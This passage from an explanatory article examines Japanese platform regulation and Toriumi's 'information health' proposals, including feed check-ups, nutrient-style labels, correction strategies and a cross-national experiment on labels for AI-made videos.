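Voluntary rules can also be unclear. In January 2026 the business group 新経済連盟 responded to a draft government code on generative AI, copyright and transparency. Companies would either follow each principle or explain why they did not. The group asked which article of the AI law the code was based on, and what would count as an adequate explanation.

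### The platform law

The other main law, the Information Distribution Platform Act, took effect in April 2025 and applies to the largest services, including X, YouTube, Facebook and TikTok. They must offer a clear way to request the removal of a post, employ people with the knowledge to examine requests, and tell the person who complained what they decided, usually within a week. They must also publish their standards for removing posts, but the companies write those standards themselves. Some people misunderstood this before the law passed, and Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) includes a note in which X users corrected a post on the subject.

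These duties concern posts that violate someone's rights, whether or not AI made them. The Kumamoto resident whose photograph somebody altered would have grounds for a request. An AI picture of a flooded street usually violates nobody's rights, so the procedure doesn't help, even if rescuers go to the wrong place because of it. Lawmakers had little agreement on broader rules. In June 2023, 新経済連盟 told the ministry that experts had not concluded in their discussions that disinformation needed immediate regulation.

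Even for illegal posts, the law regulates how companies handle complaints but does not impose a general duty to delete. Taro Komukai, a professor of information law, proposed such a duty in March 2026, in a comparison of American, European and Japanese platform law. Masahiro Sogabe explained in *小向報告へのコメント* (2026) that this is difficult because a platform often can't know whether a damaging statement about someone has a legal defence, such as being true and in the public interest. Sogabe did not think this made a duty impossible to write. Since anonymous and foreign posters are hard to catch, Sogabe suggested that Japan might need both better law enforcement and stricter rules for platforms.

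For now, victims can't count on the courts to hold a platform responsible. The entrepreneur Yusaku Maezawa sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, over fraudulent investment advertisements that impersonated Maezawa, and lost. In November 2026, 日本ファクトチェックセンター's *SNS上で広がる詐欺、自衛しかない？* reported that the court found Meta had only provided the platform, and took into account that the company reviewed advertisements and suspended some of them. The centre concluded that people will have to protect themselves unless platforms do more.

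## What does Toriumi ask of platforms and users, and does it work?

Information health is Toriumi's main proposal for dealing with filter bubbles and false information. It first appeared in January 2022 as a "Digital Diet Declaration". *Toward a Wholesome Platform for Speech* (Toriumi and Yamamoto, 2022) defined information health as a degree of "immunity" to fake news that people acquire by taking in a balanced variety of information.

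Toriumi explained the comparison with food at the round table that キム and colleagues record. Readers and services both gain from the filter bubble in the short term, so Toriumi and Yamamoto looked for a case in which people resist a short-term desire, and found one in eating. People sometimes eat less of something delicious to stay healthy, and Toriumi hoped that a similar goal could change what they read.

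The second version, *健全な言論プラットフォームに向けて ver2.0* (鳥海, 山本 and colleagues, May 2023), widened the definition to a state in which each person enjoys the "health" they seek, in an information environment that supports democracy. Immunity to fake news became one part of the definition.

The title of version 2.0 no longer includes the word "diet". Toriumi told the round table that they had chosen it without much thought, and that it made people think of restricting information. The text still uses the word as the name of a service for people who want to change their habits. The service would let them adjust how much a platform personalises what they see and, in serious cases, consult a specialist.

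Version 2.0 also deals with generative AI, which the first version left out. It compares AI-written text to a tasty poisoned apple, because the text seems plausible but readers can't tell what went into it. Sixteen people, including Sakai, wrote version 2.0, so not every line is necessarily Toriumi's view. A passage stating that generative AI does not make human brains cleverer sounds more like Sakai than Toriumi, who argued against bans five months later.

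The comparison has since appeared in local government documents. A 2025 meeting paper from Tottori Prefecture (鳥取県) recommends it for teaching people of all ages about the internet, describing it as friendlier to free expression than deleting posts. In slides for the prefecture dated 2026, Yamamoto extended it to "processed" information full of additives and warned of a flood of AI-made material.

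### What the proposals ask for

Most of Toriumi's requests concern the largest platforms. Toriumi wants them to let users see and adjust how much personalisation they get, and to mix in some items unrelated to users' past interests. Platforms should also decide how much of the front page goes to politics, business, entertainment and sport, and publish the proportions. The model is Japanese broadcasting. When the government renewed television licences in 2008, it required general channels to give at least 10% of their time to educational programmes and 20% to cultural ones.

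Platforms would also change their algorithms at certain times. In "disaster mode" they would put evacuation orders and reliable news first and slow the spread of malicious rumours. This would address the weakness of X's "For you" feed in emergencies. In "election mode" they would give parties fair exposure, limit targeted political advertising and make careless sharing harder. There are also modes for pandemics and for children, and version 2.0 added one for war.

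Toriumi and colleagues would allow platforms to delete posts or restrict accounts only when milder measures, such as warnings, have failed. They also want platforms to share survey results with researchers, including raw data where possible. X instead charges research institutions for data.

Toriumi says news organisations should disclose whether they did their own reporting or used generative AI, and should avoid spreading false posts further by reporting on them. He wants advertisers to reward the quality of a page as well as its views. He says the government should teach people how to handle information and consider a law on transparency, but must not force "health" on anyone. He asks the least of users, who should understand the attention economy and pay attention to the balance of what they read.

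Even that may be a lot to ask, since about 70% of respondents to a web survey in Version 2.0 had never heard of filter bubbles or echo chambers. The survey covered 2,197 people in November 2022. More than 60% sympathised with "healthy information consumption" and about 10% did not. But the survey defined this as following one's own interests while knowing about the risks. That is a much weaker idea than a balanced diet, so the results don't show that most people want one.

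### The check-up, the nutrient display and the recommender

The "information check-up" is named after the thorough medical examination that many Japanese adults have regularly. A program would review a record of what someone has read, assess how varied and reliable the sources are, and compare the person's social media feed with social media as a whole. 鳥海研究室 (Toriumi Laboratory) lists three displays it has produced from reading records and cluster analysis: a person's exposure to conspiracy theories, the strength of their echo chamber, and a check of their everyday reading habits.

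Version 2.0 adds more playful ideas. Users could try out the online recommendations that someone would get if they looked only at COVID-19 conspiracy theories, or only at sweets. They could also have an avatar that gains weight when they read too much sensational material and falls ill when their reading becomes one-sided. These ideas are meant to warn users, because bad information, unlike bad food, causes no pain.

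The check-up's weak point is that it compares a person's feed with social media as a whole. In the laboratory's own study of vaccine "shedding", about five posts promoted the claim for every one that denied it, and the check-up would have found no imbalance in a feed with the same ratio. A better standard would require judging which sources are reliable, and people in an echo chamber are the least likely to accept that judgement.

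The nutrient display has a similar problem. The laboratory wants to turn facts about a news item, such as its source, other opinions and related information, into numbers that readers can take in at a glance. Version 2.0 would also show who published the item, when and for what purpose, and whether a person or an AI made it. But people will disagree about a news story's purpose, which can't be measured the way calories can. The proposal acknowledges that no single number can describe an item, and it lists identifying the "nutrients" as work still to do.

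The part of the label that identifies the publisher is more practical. Originator Profile, a Japanese technology under development, attaches verified information about the publisher to a web page. It could expose a video that imitates a broadcaster's news programme, like the one after the Kumamoto earthquake of 2026, if viewers notice that this information is missing. It can't show that a genuine publisher's story is true.

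Of these tools, only the laboratory's news recommender has a reported effect on what people read. When someone opens an entertainment story, it suggests others that combine entertainment with business, sport or politics. A football fan, for instance, might get an article about who pays for a new stadium. The link to a familiar subject gives the reader a reason to click that a random political story would lack. The laboratory reports that people read more widely and clicked more, but it gives no figures and doesn't describe the test, so the size of the effect is unknown.

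Earlier work makes the result plausible. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (2020) compared what test users of another news recommender read in the month before they got it with what they read in the month they used it. Their daily reading became more varied on every measure but one. However, the news also changes from month to month, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate that from the recommender's effect.

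A newer study suggests that such tools can't do much. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a personalised news service, found that only 11.29% of 11,440 clicks went to articles the system had recommended to the reader that day. The clicks were also somewhat more concentrated than the recommendations. If other services are similar, better recommendations would change only a small part of what people read, and recommendation software would deserve less of the blame for narrow reading than Toriumi gives it.

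### When a correction makes things worse

In February 2020 a rumour spread in Japan that toilet paper would run out, and shoppers emptied the shelves. In a 2022 paper, Iizuka, Toriumi and colleagues concluded that corrections of the rumour were more likely than the rumour itself to have caused the shortage, according to a note in the University of Tokyo's October 2023 press release, *TV を上回るソーシャルメディアの自己訂正力*.

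The corrections were true, but someone who reads "There is plenty of toilet paper, so don't panic" learns that other people are panicking. The reader may believe the message and still buy a few extra packs, since nervous shoppers can empty a shop even when the factories have full warehouses.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people see the rumour and 2,000 of them decide to stock up. A correction then reaches all 10,000, along with 990,000 people who had not heard the rumour. It persuades half of the 2,000 not to stock up, so there are 1,000 fewer buyers. But if only 1% of the 990,000 stock up just in case, that adds 9,900 buyers.

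Toriumi's laboratory therefore recommends that people repost a correction only if they had already seen the rumour. This probably helps because people who follow each other tend to see the same things, so the correction mostly reaches those who need it. In the example, it might reach 8,000 people who saw the rumour and 20,000 who didn't, which would mean 800 fewer buyers from the first group and 200 more from the second. The laboratory also found that the best amount of correction depends on how believable the rumour is. When a rumour is convincing, more people need to be talked out of buying, which justifies a wider correction.

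The rule comes from the analysis of one shortage, and it is hard to follow because users don't know what their followers have seen. Platforms do know, and both versions of the proposal call for platforms to show fact-checks to people who saw the false story. That would work better than relying on millions of users to hold back. The 2022 version also suggests showing fact-checks of very widespread stories to other people, which could repeat the mistake in a shortage.

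The advice also suits rumours about shortages and bank runs better than it suits false rescue requests. In a shortage or bank run, people have reason to act on what they expect others to do. A false rescue request does harm by sending a crew to the wrong place, and telling more people that the address doesn't exist won't send more crews there.

The press release is about a successful correction. When new forms of the coronavirus appeared in late 2020, Japanese media called them *henishu* (変異種), roughly "mutant species". Experts pointed out that the correct word was *henikabu* (変異株), or "variant strain". Lim, Toriumi and colleagues tracked both words in 7,162,999 posts on X and 7,888 television news items. The wrong word began to decline on X at the end of December, slightly earlier than on television, and by February 2021 the correct one accounted for more than 90% of uses.

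Users who reposted influencers with expert knowledge switched early. Six of the ten most reposted posts came from influencers, three of whom were doctors. People who reposted traditional media and news portals switched earlier than the average user, but many kept using the old word. After March 2021, those who still used it cited YouTube more than any other source. The researchers suspect that some did so to show they disagreed with mainstream science.

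This case differs from the toilet-paper case mostly in people's incentives. Hearing that others use the wrong word gives nobody a reason to use it too, so a correction can reach everyone without doing harm. Changing a word is also easy. Many users probably copied the new term from a doctor or a headline without ever having held a false belief about viruses. The study shows that experts can spread correct usage quickly, and perhaps that they led the change. But people who follow doctors may have been readier to switch anyway, and the University of Tokyo warns against generalising from a single case.

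### Do AI labels help?

Version 2.0 would have labels show whether a person or an AI made an item. 澁谷, who also studied copied posts after the Noto earthquake, led an experiment without Toriumi to test whether such labels help. *生成AI時代における偽誤情報流通と認知特性の解明に関する研究・調査* (澁谷's laboratory, 2026) reported results from 5,443 people in Japan, the United States, Germany, France and Indonesia.

The researchers used a commercial AI tool to turn eight fact-checking articles into videos, four about false information and four about true information. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One saw the videos without any warning, another saw a small TikTok-style label inside each video, and the third first read a prominent notice that AI had made the video. All participants rated the videos' accuracy on a seven-point scale.

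The small label had no measurable effect on how accurate people rated the videos, although it raised the share of "can't say" answers by 2.18 percentage points. The prominent message lowered the accuracy ratings. Neither warning made people better at telling true videos from false ones. People's attitudes to AI, their personalities and their tendency to believe conspiracy theories affected the ratings more than the design of the warning did.

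But AI had made both the true and the false videos, so an "AI" label could not have helped even a perfectly logical viewer tell them apart. The label would be much more informative after an earthquake, when AI-made tsunami footage circulates beside real recordings. The experiment shows that "AI-made" is a poor substitute for "false", but not that labels would fail to expose a deepfake of a disaster.

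However, the prominent message also makes people doubt accurate videos. After the Kumamoto earthquake, users were already dismissing footage that was probably genuine. 澁谷's laboratory concludes that small labels are not enough by themselves, and calls for education and more open platform data. 澁谷 thinks there is no single solution, and version 2.0 says the same.

### Who decides what is healthy?

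Toriumi and Yamamoto warned in 2022 that "information health fascism" could result if a government defined what information is healthy, and version 2.0 cites Nazi Germany's use of the idea of health. Under their proposal, people keep the right to a one-sided diet of information, and nobody may force them to have a check-up.

This protects freedom, but it makes "health" hard to define. If each person decides what it means, someone who happily reads only about video games is healthy. If health requires balance, somebody has to define balance. Toriumi and Yamamoto recognised a version of this problem when they noted that the specialists who advise people on their information diet could influence those people's opinions.

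The special modes shift much of the decision-making to companies. During an election, users would lose some control over the algorithm, and the platform would decide which media were reliable. In wartime, version 2.0 calls for platforms to identify objectively which states are breaking international law, a question on which governments and courts often disagree. Outside experts would supervise some decisions, but through committees that the companies set up. Disaster mode is easier to defend, since an evacuation order has an official source and most people agree on its purpose.

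The central medical claim also needs more evidence, since neither version of the proposal cites a study showing that people who read a wider range of views become better at spotting false stories. Variety might help some readers compare accounts, but it might also expose others to conspiracy theories they would never otherwise have seen.

Toriumi seems to accept that variety is not enough. At the round table, Kim Hang suggested that TikTok had grown quickly because its algorithm offered users a wider range of material. Toriumi replied that even with more variety, TikTok felt somehow unhealthy.

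### Will companies give up income?

The proposals rely heavily on competition. If platforms had to reveal how their algorithms work, users and publishers could avoid harmful platforms, and investors might treat information health as they treat environmental standards. But users would have to care enough to leave a service that their friends still use. The comparison with food suggests that voluntary measures may not be enough, because Japanese law requires food manufacturers to print calorie counts on their products.

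Toriumi's more practical answer is that variety can be profitable. For example, music listeners with wider tastes stay longer with a streaming service. But a subscription service earns money for as long as the customer stays. A site that depends on advertising earns money from each visit, so a sensational story can be profitable even if the reader never returns. Toriumi also told the round table that companies often don't do something simply because it wouldn't make money.

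A year-long trial of the laboratory's recommender on a large news site would be a better test. Without one, companies have little reason to believe that the healthier option is also more profitable.

Yamamoto has argued that removing false posts one at a time is like whack-a-mole as long as the attention economy stays the same. Yamamoto's slides for a communications ministry panel cite X's payments and the false posts after the Noto earthquake as an example. Version 2.0 states that nobody yet knows what could replace the attention economy. In the meantime, it proposes paying for content partly based on its quality.

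A narrower proposal is for platforms to consider suspending payments to users who spread sensational information, especially during elections. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Japan* (2026), a summary of a Japan Times article, attributes it to a professor at the International University of Japan without naming them. The professor is very likely Shinichi Yamaguchi, who works there, co-signed the first version of Toriumi's proposal and helped to write the second.

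This would weaken the motive of people who post only for money, including the impression zombies, without requiring anyone to delete posts. It would do nothing about people who want to change an election result or who earn their money from scams. Platforms would also have to decide what counts as sensational, and a candidate's supporters would complain if their videos lost income while a rival's did not. Suspending payments for all election-related posts during the campaign would avoid most of that argument, but serious independent reporters would lose income too.
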